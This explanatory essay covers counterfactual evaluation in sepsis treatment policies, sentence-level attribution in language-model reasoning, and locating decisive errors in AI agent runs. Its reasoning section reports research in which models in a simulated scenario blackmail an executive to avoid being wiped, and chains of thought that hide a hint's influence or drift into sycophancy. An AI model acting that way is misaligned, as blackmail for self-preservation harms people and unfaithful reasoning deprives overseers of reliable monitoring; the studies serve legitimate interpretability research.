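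A share of variance describes a whole collection of runs and can't explain one flood, even with a perfect simulator. For the Snake River in 2011, the useful evidence came from changing the releases and recalculating what the water would have done. This was possible because Rougé and colleagues had the simulated inflows for every day, and those inflows didn't depend on what the operators of the uppermost dam decided.

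## Treatment decisions in sepsis, where the past cannot be rerun

Rougé and colleagues could recalculate the 2011 flood with different releases, but doctors can't do the same for a patient's illness. Researchers cannot go back and give less fluid on Monday to a patient who died on Thursday, so they have to infer the effect of an early dose from records, mostly of other people.

Sepsis is a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Doctors support the patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that narrow the blood vessels). Excess fluid can build up in the tissues and harm the organs later, so a dose of fluid that improves blood pressure today may still lower the patient's chance of survival.

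### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, used reinforcement learning to look for better doses. They built their system, the AI Clinician, from the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital:

1. Divide up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps, each described by 48 variables such as vital signs and laboratory results.
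2. Group similar steps into 750 states, and add two final states for death and discharge.
3. Sort the doses of each treatment into five levels, which gives 25 possible actions.
4. Count how often each action led from one state to another, leaving out transitions that occurred fewer than five times.
5. Give a reward of 100 at the end if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died, with nothing in between.
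6. Compute the policy with the highest expected return.

They did this 500 times with different groupings and kept the policy that looked safest on held-out patients. They tested it on 79,073 admissions elsewhere in the United States. The estimated value of the AI Clinician's policy was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' decisions. On average, the policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor. Doctors gave vasopressors 17% of the time in the test data, and would have given them 30% of the time under the policy.

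An improvement that large is hard to believe. If we ignore the small discount for late rewards, a value of 84.5 means that about 8% of patients die, and including the discount lowers that figure further. Actual hospital mortality in the test data was 16.4%, so the policy would have to prevent more than half of all deaths. Komorowski and colleagues note that 10 to 15 years of attempts at new treatments had failed to reduce sepsis mortality.

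### Matching doses and sensible features

As further evidence, Komorowski and colleagues reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones, and rose as the gap widened in either direction. They also trained a model to predict whether each drug would be given and listed the variables it relied on, most of which doctors would consider sensible.

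The mortality pattern can appear for a worthless policy. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, drew the same kind of graph in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. Both produced the same U-shaped curve, with the fewest deaths where the doses given matched the policy's. For vasopressors, the curves were indistinguishable from that of a learned policy.

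Sicker patients get larger doses and also die more often. Most dose levels are tiny compared with the largest, so most recommendations are close to zero on the scale of the graph. The gap between the actual and recommended dose therefore mainly measures how much treatment the patient received, and so how sick the patient was.

Agreement with doctors is still a common measure of how good a treatment policy is. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026), for example, reports how often its policy picks the treatment that the doctor chose. A policy that always agreed would save as many patients as the doctors do, and one that disagrees may be better or worse. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) instead uses regression to relate disagreement to patients' outcomes. Regression can adjust for differences in severity, but only those that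 the records capture.

Checking one decision at a time also misses the effects of earlier treatment, as it did with the dams, because the patient's state at hour 40 reflects the fluid given at hour 4. Even a low rate of disagreement with the doctors compounds over a stay. If a policy has a 90% chance of matching the doctors on each decision, independently of the others, it matches all 13 decisions in an average stay for only about 25% of patients.

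A list of influential features is even less informative about survival. In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Jeter, Josef and colleagues imagine a policy that copies the doctors for most patients but withdraws treatment from anyone with many other illnesses. A feature list for this policy would show that other illnesses matter, which sounds reasonable, but it would not show that the policy stops treating the sickest patients. Komorowski and colleagues reply in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They defend the list as a summary of overall behaviour but agree that it cannot explain the treatment of an individual patient.

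Jeter and colleagues also built their own version of the system, which recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. They blamed this partly on the delayed reward, since the policy gets no reward for keeping blood pressure up. Komorowski and colleagues replied that this was a different model and a single case. They also defended the delayed reward, because treatments that improve blood pressure or urine output in the short term have sometimes worsened survival.

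### Off-policy evaluation over a long stay

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well one policy would do from records of decisions made under another. A common method is importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have chosen. With N patients, the estimated value is

V = (1/N) Σ wᵢGᵢ, where wᵢ = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_doc(aₜ | sₜ).

Here Gᵢ is the return for patient i, and π and π_doc are the probabilities that the new policy and the doctors would choose the treatment the patient received. The weight is a product over every decision in the stay.

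Suppose doctors are equally likely to choose either of two options at each decision, while the new policy always picks a particular one. Half of the records match the policy on one decision, and each of those gets a weight of 2. Only 1 in 1,024 matches on ten decisions, and its weight is 1,024. A database of 10,000 patients would contain about ten such records, so one more death among them would lower the estimated survival rate by about 10 percentage points. For twenty decisions, the expected number of matching records is about 0.01.

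Gottesman and colleagues found the problem in real sepsis data. Of 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average received treatment that fully matched the learned policy. Their stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched just 167 patients. The basic estimates were wrong by many orders of magnitude and fell outside the possible range of −100 to 100.

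Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of N, which keeps the estimate within range but introduces bias. Komorowski and colleagues used this version. They also softened their policy to choose the recommended treatment 99% of the time and something else 1% of the time, so no record has a weight of exactly zero. But if the 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 actions, each departure from the recommendation makes a record's weight about 2,400 times smaller, other things being equal.

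The bias is easy to see in a policy of giving no drugs. In the AI Clinician study, this policy usually scored higher than the doctors, which Jeter and colleagues took as a sign of a flawed evaluation. The only records that match the policy come from the healthiest patients, who needed no drugs. Komorowski and colleagues gave the same explanation, but argued that it could not account for their own result because the AI Clinician gives more vasopressor than doctors do. That rules out this bias as the full explanation, but the patients whose treatment matched the AI Clinician's may still have been unusual in other ways.

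Simulating patients from the learned model avoids the weights. Komorowski and colleagues reported that such simulations of the doctors' policy gave a mortality of 22.47%, almost the same as the actual 22.5%. But this tests the model on treatments that doctors gave, so it is weak evidence about a policy that treats patients differently. When Gottesman and colleagues used a model to evaluate a learned policy, the estimate implied that no patient would ever die.

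The number of decisions also depends on how researchers divide up time. Jeter and colleagues criticised the four-hour steps because a patient's blood pressure can collapse, and recover with vasopressors, within a single step. The averaged record may then show a patient with normal blood pressure who was given a vasopressor for no apparent reason. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) investigates such concerns with a controlled comparison of 1-, 2-, 4- and 8-hour steps. But shorter steps make importance sampling harder, since 72 hours contain 72 one-hour decisions instead of 18 four-hour ones.

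Fixed time steps can also hide a policy's faults during evaluation. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* describes a simulated trial in which policies trained on fixed time steps adapted poorly when the time between decisions varied. Evaluation on old records could not reveal this problem if the records were divided into the same steps.

Matching records are still scarce. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports the effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted patients who would provide as much information. For a model fitted to imitate doctors' doses, it was 2.46 out of 500 patients. An earlier study that the paper cites had 3.33 out of 2,531. Gottesman and colleagues suggest evaluating policies that stay close to what doctors already do, which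 leaves more usable records but makes it harder to discover a much better treatment.

### Records that sway the estimate

Another method, fitted Q-evaluation, can evaluate a new policy even if no patient's entire treatment matched it. It estimates the value of a treatment from similar recorded cases, adding each case's immediate reward to the estimated value of what the new policy would do next. Repeating this step carries information about outcomes back to the estimates for earlier decisions. In effect, the method combines parts of different patients' records into a course of treatment that no patient may have received.

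Such a chain may depend on one bad link. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, look for these links by working out how the estimate would change without each recorded transition. If v is the estimated value of the policy and v₋ⱼ is the estimate without transition j, its influence is

|v₋ⱼ − v| / |v|.

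This is the exact effect of removing a transition, not a derivative like the influence functions used in data attribution. Gottesman and colleagues derived formulas that compute this effect for two common versions of fitted Q-evaluation without repeating the whole calculation for each transition.

They flag any transition with an influence above 5% and show it to a doctor, who judges whether a patient in that state would plausibly respond that way. If a flagged transition leads to a state where no similar patient received the treatment that the policy recommends, the records cannot support an evaluation at all. They tried this on simulated cancer patients, for whom they could calculate the true value of a policy:

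| Simulated records | Error in the estimate | What the method flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of data | under 1% | Nothing |
| Too little data | 38% | A sequence that ends where there are no comparable cases |
| Somewhat variable responses | 8% | Typical responses, which a doctor could confirm |
| Some extreme responses | 23% | Highly unusual responses, which a doctor could reject |

Gottesman and colleagues then evaluated a policy for treating low blood pressure on 346 real intensive-care stays, with 6,863 transitions. The method flagged six of these transitions. In one, which had an influence of 29%, a patient's blood pressure appeared to plunge, yet nobody gave any treatment. The patient was alert and had normal urine output, and blood pressure was stable before and after. An intensive-care doctor concluded that the reading was probably an error or a harmless brief dip. In another, treatment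 seemed to come too late after a patient deteriorated, which the doctor attributed to a wrong timestamp. After the researchers corrected the two records, neither transition was influential.

With this method, a doctor can check a handful of transitions instead of thousands. It finds the records an estimate depends on, but it doesn't show which doses saved or harmed a patient. Like data attribution, it can also miss an error that two similar records share. If doctors routinely acted on something that nobody wrote down, every record may look plausible even though the estimate is wrong.

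### Replaying the same patient

Off-policy evaluation gives an average over many patients, but a family or a court may want to know whether a particular patient would have lived with different treatment. Developers can sometimes answer this kind of counterfactual question about a software agent by rerunning it from a saved state. A patient's treatment cannot be rerun, so the answer has to come from a causal model.

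*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) uses a structural causal model, which treats each outcome as a fixed function of the patient's state, the treatment and unobserved noise. The noise represents everything else that affects the outcome but isn't in the records.

Suppose 60% of patients in a certain state survive without a drug and 80% survive with it. Give each patient a hidden number u, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Without the drug, the patient survives if u is below 0.6. With it, the patient survives if u is below 0.8. For a patient who died without the drug, the calculation goes like this:

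1. Infer the noise. The patient died, so u must be at least 0.6.
2. Change the treatment. Give the drug, but keep the same range for u.
3. Replay. The patient now survives if u is between 0.6 and 0.8, which is half of the range.

The answer is 50% rather than the 80% that applies to a new patient, because this patient's death is evidence that they were harder to save.

Over a hospital stay, Oberst and Sontag infer the noise at every step. There are many possible next states, so they use what they call a Gumbel-max model, in which the next state is the j with the largest value of

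log P(j | s, a) + gⱼ,

where s is the current state, a is the treatment and the gⱼ are random numbers from a particular bell-like distribution. They draw sets of gⱼ that would have produced the recorded states, then replay the stay with the new treatments and the same gⱼ. Until a treatment differs, the replay is identical to the record.

They tested this on a simple sepsis simulator. They generated 1,000 patients treated by a nearly optimal policy, then hid the patients' glucose levels and whether they had diabetes. A new policy learned from the incomplete records was much worse than the original, but its estimated performance was better under both weighted importance sampling and simulation from the learned model. The average over the counterfactual replays overestimated the new policy just as much.

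The individual replays were more useful because they led to a chart on which a doctor could see why the counterfactuals were wrong. About 10% of the patients had died but would supposedly have lived under the new policy. In one case that Oberst and Sontag examined, the policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. All five replays of that case still ended with the patient going home, because the learned model did not include glucose.

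### Different causal models, different answers

A more basic objection is that many causal models can fit the same data but give different answers for an individual patient. In the example, suppose instead that patients given the drug survive if u is above 0.2. Survival is still 60% without the drug and 80% with it. But the patient who died had a u of at least 0.6, so the drug would certainly have saved them, and the answer changes from 50% to 100%. No trial, however large, can distinguish the two models, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

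The models differ on whether the drug ever kills someone who would have lived without it. In the new version, it kills people with u below 0.2. If we assume that a drug that helps on average never does this, the answer is 50%. Oberst and Sontag extend the assumption to more than two outcomes with a condition called counterfactual stability. Under this condition, a patient who had outcome i could have had outcome j under a different treatment only if that treatment raises the probability of j relative to that of i. The Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition.

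They acknowledge that data cannot test the assumption. It generally seems reasonable, but some treatments harm people who would have recovered without them, and excess fluid in sepsis may be one.

Other researchers report a range instead of choosing one model. In the example, the range over all models that fit is 50% to 100%. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out that such ranges are often too wide to be useful and get wider over a sequence of decisions. If the chance of a good result at each of ten steps could be anything from 50% to 100%, the chance of ten good results could be anything from 0.1% to 100%. The paper narrows the ranges by adding two assumptions about the causal model, which are also untestable but weaker than assuming a single model.

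*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) also accounts for uncertainty in the probabilities, which researchers have to estimate from limited records. If the survival rates of 60% and 80% could each be off by 5 percentage points, the lower end of the range in the example falls from 50% to 29%.

### Searching for a better sequence of doses

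Doctors reviewing a case without a particular alternative in mind can ask for the smallest change in treatment that would have led to a better result. A 2021 method by Tsirtsis and colleagues searches for a better treatment sequence that differs from the original in at most k actions. It uses the Gumbel-max model and works only with a fixed list of actions.

Doses usually vary continuously. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, measure the difference between two sequences of doses a and a′ as

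D = Σₜ |aₜ − a′ₜ| / (|aₜ| + δ),

where δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Adding one unit to a dose of 10 therefore counts much less than adding it to a dose of 1. They train a policy to increase the return minus a penalty proportional to D. Doctors can also fix the dose in certain states.

In an example with a diabetic patient, the original insulin doses over one hour had a return of 12.8. An alternative sequence, at a distance of 1.13 from the original, had a return of 13.7 while following a rule to give 0.03 units whenever blood glucose fell below 100 mg/dL. AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that the method found better sequences in over 50–80% of cases in tests on simulated diabetes and a simulated spacecraft landing.

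Dong and colleagues avoid the argument over causal models by using a simulator, but they don't infer the original patient's noise, so each alternative starts from the same state with new random noise. They also count a case as a success if any of several attempts beats the original, so some successes may be due to luck. For diabetes, the US Food and Drug Administration has at least approved a simulator. The sepsis studies had to learn their models from the same incomplete records that make evaluation difficult.

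### Evidence from trials

Komorowski and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the AI Clinician would need testing in clinical trials, and in 2019 that it was nowhere near ready for use as a medical device. The 2026 studies of learned sepsis policies described above still rely on old records. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies* warns that its estimates do not measure changes in mortality.

Trials of sepsis treatments usually compare fixed strategies. The ARISE FLUIDS trial (Peake and Macdonald, 2026, *Arise fluids*) compared larger volumes of fluid with earlier use of vasopressors in septic shock, because doctors had not agreed on which was better. A trial like this can test the AI Clinician's general tendency to recommend less fluid and more vasopressor, but not the timing of the dose changes it recommends for each patient.

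The same problem arises with vasopressin, which doctors often add to another vasopressor. The Bottom Line's *OVISS* reviews a study that used reinforcement learning to decide when to start the drug, and suggests that a more individual approach might show benefits that earlier trials missed.

A trial could test such a policy by randomly assigning some patients to doctors who see its recommendations and others to doctors who don't. The trial would randomise each patient once for the whole policy, so every patient would count equally, however many decisions their treatment involved. The difference in survival between the two groups would be the total effect of offering the recommendations, but it wouldn't show which patients they had saved.

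## Which sentences of a model's reasoning decide its answer

A patient's illness happens once, but researchers can rerun a language model's reasoning thousands of times. A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought, often thousands of words long, before it answers. Each new word depends on all the text so far, so an early sentence can settle the answer long before the model states it. The text is also the model's whole state. A researcher can copy it up to any sentence and let the model continue from there, and because the model picks its words partly at random, each rollout may end differently. (This is harder when the steps use tools that change files or send messages.)

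Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used such rollouts to find which sentences matter. They chose ten maths problems that a 14-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 solved 25% to 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect trace (the written record of one chain of thought). The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences, and the researchers generated 100 rollouts per sentence. Another language model sorted the sentences into eight types, such as planning, recalling facts, calculating and expressing uncertainty (including backtracking).

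### Forcing an answer or resampling the rest

The older way to score a sentence is to interrupt the model. After each sentence, the researcher adds a phrase that leads straight to a final answer, does this 100 times and records the answers. If Fᵢ is the distribution of answers after sentence i, then

forced-answer importance = D(Fᵢ₋₁ ‖ Fᵢ), where D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) ), summed over the possible answers a.

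D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are the same. With two possible answers, D is 0.51 for a change from 50:50 to 90:10 and 0.0008 for a change from 50:50 to 52:48.

Bogdan and colleagues' alternative lets the model finish its reasoning:

1. Generate 100 rollouts that start just after sentence Sᵢ, and record the answers A.
2. Generate 100 that start just before it, so that the model writes a new sentence Tᵢ in its place and carries on to an answer A′.
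3. From the second set, keep only the rollouts in which Tᵢ differs in meaning from Sᵢ.
4. Compare the answers: counterfactual importance = D( p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ).

Calculation sentences changed forced answers the most, but planning and backtracking sentences had the highest counterfactual importance. Bogdan and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the test on an 8-billion-parameter model.

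As a simplified example, suppose a model chooses at random between two plans, one leading to the answer 19 and the other to 20. It always carries out its plan correctly, and it guesses 20 if interrupted before the calculation.

| Point in the trace | Answers 19 if forced to answer now | Answers 19 if allowed to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Before the plan | 0% | 50% |
| After choosing the first plan | 0% | 100% |
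| After the calculation | 100% | 100% |

When measured with forced answers, the plan had no effect on the answer, and the calculation accounted for all of it. Resampling showed instead that the plan determined the answer and that the calculation followed from the plan. The results differ because a forced answer cuts off everything the plan would have led to and so leaves out its indirect effect, while resampling measures the total effect. Forced answers are still useful for finding out when the text contains enough to answer the question.

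### From 20 binary digits to 19

In one of the ten problems, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first multiplied 5 by 4 and got 20. But the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero doesn't count, so the correct answer is 19.

The model reached 20 in sentence 8. The share of rollouts that ended in the right answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model suggested converting the number to decimal instead. Sentence 13 had the highest counterfactual importance in the trace, although it contains no calculation. Bogdan and colleagues did not detect its role when they forced the model to answer immediately.

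The calculation takes up most of the next 28 sentences. In decimal the number is

6 × 65,536 + 6 × 4,096 + 6 × 256 + 6 × 16 + 6 = 419,430,

which lies between 2¹⁸ = 262,144 and 2¹⁹ = 524,288, so it has 19 binary digits. The model then noticed the conflict with its earlier answer, repeated the calculation and suggested that leading zeros might explain the difference. It continued to hesitate for several more sentences before every rollout ended in 19.

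Bogdan and colleagues list five sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13 in other rollouts. Two proposed converting the number, either to decimal or "step by step", and led to the right answer. The other three, including one that began by writing the first digit as 0110, led to a wrong answer.

Rollouts can also show how one sentence affects another. The researchers measure how much more often a later sentence, or one close to it in meaning, appears when the earlier sentence is present. While solving a problem about counting the digits in page numbers, the model remarked that its result seemed large. This remark raised the probability of each of five later checking sentences by 0.25 to 0.32, but the trace still ended in a wrong answer.

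### Evidence from attention

Bogdan and colleagues also found that some of the network's 1,920 attention heads, the components that compute attention weights, concentrate on a few earlier sentences. The researchers call these receiver heads. Receiver heads attend most to planning, uncertainty and checking sentences, and little to calculations.

Sentences that receive more of this attention also tend to have larger effects on later sentences in the rollouts, but the rank correlation averages only 0.22. A sentence's position in the trace also affects its attention score. When the researchers switched off 512 receiver heads, accuracy fell from 64% to 28%. Switching off 512 other heads lowered it to 37%. With 256 heads the difference was small, with 49% accuracy after switching off receiver heads and 53% after switching off others.

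In another test, the researchers hid one sentence from all later words and measured how much the model's predictions for those words changed. In the binary-digits trace, this test linked the model's first doubt about the answer 20 to its later discovery of the conflict and to its explanation about leading zeros.

The effects measured by hiding a sentence had an average correlation of 0.20 with those measured by resampling, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Hiding a sentence measures its direct effect, while resampling measures its total effect, so the two should agree most when sentences are close together. The correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 traces, so the measures are related, but too weakly for either to replace the other. Hiding a sentence also puts the network in a situation that did not occur in training.

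*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applied the attention score to a 7-billion-parameter model and found that many high-scoring sentences contained planning or reflection on the reasoning so far. This supports the attention result but doesn't test whether those sentences changed the answer.

### Ideas that come back

Deleting a sentence may achieve little if the model writes the same thing two sentences later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore measure an idea's resilience:

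1. Delete the sentence and let the model continue from that point.
2. Find the sentence in the new text that is closest in meaning to the deleted one.
3. If it is close enough, the idea has come back. Delete that sentence too and continue from there.
4. Stop when nothing matches. The number of rounds the idea survived is its resilience.

They then calculate importance only from the rollouts in which the idea stays away:

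counterfactual++ importance = D( p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ).

They applied this to a simulated blackmail scenario that Aengus Lynch and colleagues designed in 2025. An AI assistant learns from a company's emails that an executive who is having an affair will wipe the assistant at 5pm. The researchers took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four open models and generated 100 rollouts per sentence.

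Some of the traces contain statements that the assistant's survival comes first. These statements had little measured effect on the outcome, although they could easily be read as the motive. They had the lowest resilience of any type of sentence, disappearing after about one to four rounds, and their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. With only two possible outcomes, this would correspond to a shift of two to four percentage points from an even split. Planning sentences had a larger effect. The simpler measure, which does not account for ideas that return, had shown little difference between types of sentence.

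Macar and colleagues describe this as a null finding and don't claim to have settled whether the models were trying to preserve themselves. Deleting the statement leaves the emails about the wipe in place, so a model could still respond to the threat without mentioning it.

The larger effect of planning also needs some caution, because keeping only rollouts in which an idea never returns selects them by what happened later. A rollout without any plan to blackmail the executive is unlikely to end in blackmail, regardless of why the model dropped the plan. The evaluation of the no-drug policy for sepsis had a similar problem.

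### Sentences the model would not have written

Researchers often test a chain of thought by inserting a sentence they wrote. Macar and colleagues compared this with sampling many continuations from the model and choosing a sentence with the desired meaning, such as doubt or an ethical concern.

In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, sentences inserted from outside had almost no effect on the outcome, whether they were handwritten, taken from other models or written by the same model in other contexts. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and some eliminated the behaviour entirely. Researchers who rely on handwritten sentences may therefore wrongly conclude that the reasoning has no influence.

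The researchers also checked how often an insertion had no effect on the text immediately after it:

| Inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| From the same model in another context | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Resampled in context | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

The model ignored resampled sentences least often in the first two scenarios but most often in maths, so the advantage of resampling varies by task. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections to a calculation depend less on context.

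### A hint that the model never mentions

A chain of thought can leave out something that influenced the answer. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions along with a hint that a professor favoured a wrong answer. They found 40 questions on which the hint increased how often the model chose that answer by more than 10 percentage points, and for each they picked a trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

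They then copied the first few sentences of each trace into a prompt that contained the question but no hint, and generated 100 rollouts. They repeated this with more and more of the trace. Any remaining influence of the hint had to come through the copied text.

The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually with the number of sentences copied. The hint seems to have slightly biased many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to backtrack. Across the traces, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. When the share rises gradually, no single sentence decides the answer, and a monitor that looks for one false statement may find nothing.

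*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) examined more than 200,000 rollouts from four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and also found that models' agreement with a user's mistaken view built up gradually. Simple classifiers using the models' internal activations could identify sentences that committed a model to agreeing, with a balanced accuracy of 74% to 85%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The result is different if the hint stays in the prompt. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, asked a small model to judge who was in the wrong in everyday disputes. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one step that clearly changed the probability of its final answer, compared with 15% with a hint. The hint could influence the answer throughout, so the answer depended little on what the model wrote. Decisions about whether to refuse a request may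 also settle early. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), continuations varied very little once a model had written 20% of its reasoning.

### How rare are decisive steps?

Du and colleagues measure a step's importance by how much it changes the probability of the trace's final answer. This change is the share of the reward that RUDDER would assign to the step if the reward were 1 for reaching that answer. Unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence, this measure shows whether the step made the answer more or less likely, and it isn't affected when probability shifts among the other answers.

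In a 1.7-billion-parameter model with its reasoning mode off, only about 2% of steps on maths problems clearly changed the probability by more than 0.1, based on 50 rollouts per step. The percentage was lower with reasoning on. In that mode, steps that expressed uncertainty were among the most likely to matter in correct solutions, as in *Thought Anchors*, but so were calculations. These results therefore only partly replicate that paper's findings, though the model was much smaller and the measure was different.

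Like RUDDER, this measure assigns no importance to a step that the model was certain to write, even if the answer depends on it. Bogdan and colleagues try to avoid this by keeping only rollouts in which the model writes a different sentence. But if the model nearly always writes the same thing, few such rollouts remain, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimate becomes unreliable with fewer than about ten. The result also depends on the threshold for "different", which they set at the median similarity in their data, a convenient but arbitrary choice.

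Reading the text is a poor substitute for rollouts. In one geometry solution, the model twice suggested it might have made a mistake. The first suggestion had no effect on the probability of its final answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94% by uncovering a wrong sign. Language models that tried to identify the important steps from the text alone did better than chance, but far worse than the best accuracy possible given the noise in the rollouts. Training them on the task helped a lot with incorrect solutions and much less with correct ones.

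Accuracy may jump sharply after a sentence simply because the remaining work now fits within the rollout's length limit, even if the model could have solved the problem without that sentence. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, checked this by letting two small models start from scratch with the same total number of tokens. The existing text provided something that a fresh start could not in only 1 of 178 combinations of problem and model. Continuing from that text did save work, and it beat starting again in all nine cases where Bulut could compare the two with exactly equal budgets.

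### Fewer rollouts

At 100 rollouts per sentence, a trace of 144 sentences needs 14,400 rollouts. When about half the rollouts are correct, the difference in accuracy between two neighbouring sentences still has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Even if no sentence mattered, about seven of the 144 would appear to shift accuracy by more than 14 points.

In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) found that most of the jitter from one step to the next is noise of this kind. With hundreds of rollouts per step, the curves became smooth except at a few sharp turns. They therefore find the turns first, then pool data from neighbouring steps between them. Pooling the data and testing fewer positions together cut the number of tokens to about an eighth, with only a small increase in error. At the largest turns, smoothing was slightly worse than using the raw data. They tested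 the method only on multiple-choice questions with fairly short reasoning.

Another option is to spread the rollouts over many traces. Macar and colleagues had a model decide whether to interview job applicants, generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé and ran one rollout from each sentence. They then averaged the effects of similar sentences. For one résumé, a remark that the decision was only about an interview raised the chance of a yes by 7.5 percentage points. The statement "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a no 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier text had already determined the answer. This method shows what a model tends to rely on, but it can't explain a particular trace.

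Forced answers may still be useful for a first search that needs little computation. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) compares a model's forced answers at up to 16 points in a trace to choose where to branch during training. In maths, this takes about 1% of the computation of a training step. In one example, ten points chosen this way covered over three times as much change in the success rate as ten points chosen by uncertainty about the next word. The compared points are far apart, so a plan and its calculation may fall in the same interval. It would then matter less that forced answers credit the calculation rather than the plan.

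The approach that takes the least compute uses no rollouts. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, remove one sentence at a time and measure how much the model's probability for each later sentence falls. The number of passes through the model grows in proportion to the number of sentences, so a trace of 144 sentences needs roughly 150. Their scores predicted the effects of removing sentences better than the attention-hiding method from *Thought Anchors* did. But the later text stays fixed, so the method can't show that the model might never have converted 66666 to decimal without sentence 13.

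## Finding the step that made an AI agent fail

An AI agent here is a language model that also runs code, edits files, searches the web or sends messages, often alongside other agents. It is harder to rerun than a chain of thought because its state includes everything those actions have changed. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an ordinary program raises an error where it breaks, while an agent may carry on after a bad early decision whose consequences appear only many steps later.

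*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a team of agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. At step 12, a web-browsing agent fetched a table with the information they needed. At step 16, another agent misread the table and left *Demon Slayer* out of a top ten. At step 19, the team answered five films instead of six. Someone debugging the system would see the wrong answer at step 19 but would need to fix the misreading at step 16.

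In 2025, Shaokun Zhang and colleagues released a benchmark for this kind of search, called Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs. For each run, human annotators read the transcript and named the decisive error, which is the earliest step at which replacing a wrong action with a correct one would have turned failure into success:

t\* = min { t : the run succeeds if step t is corrected }.

The definition describes an intervention, but neither the annotators nor the first automated methods carried one out. Those methods had a language model read the whole transcript at once, read it one step at a time, or narrow down the location by repeatedly choosing one half of the transcript. The best of them found the right step about 14% of the time, according to *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026).

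### Reading transcripts in 2026

About two-thirds of the Who&When runs are short, averaging 9 steps, and the rest average 29. Picking a step at random finds the decisive error in about 16% of the short runs and 6% of the long ones, so the early methods did little better than chance.

Newer models do much better with no special method. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, prompted five recent commercial models, which found the right step in 43% to 52% of the short runs and 25% to 39% of the long ones. (The long-run scores are all multiples of 1/28, so the test probably had only 28 long runs, and small differences between models mean little.)

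Deng and colleagues' method, DeFA, has a language model link each step to the earlier steps whose content it used. The model then marks steps that may have broken the task's requirements and follows the links to find where each problem came from and what it affected. Finally, it chooses the step that, if corrected, would most plausibly have made the run succeed.

Other methods feed the transcript to an open model and use its internal activations at each step instead of its written answer. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, train a small network to recognise the decisive step from these activations. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, train their method on failed runs without labels showing where each one went wrong, but use some labelled runs to choose the settings.

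Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues also describe why it is a mistake to score each step separately. In one run, a wrong click at step 12 opened an irrelevant page, and the agent spent the following steps trying to recover. The recovery attempts look more suspicious than the click, so a separate score for each step tends to pick one that is too late. Their method, SOAP, therefore gives each step some of the suspicion that falls on later steps:

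new score of step i = Sᵢ + γBᵢ,

where Sᵢ is the step's own score, Bᵢ is the average score of the later steps, weighted by how much attention they pay to step i, and γ is between 0 and 1.

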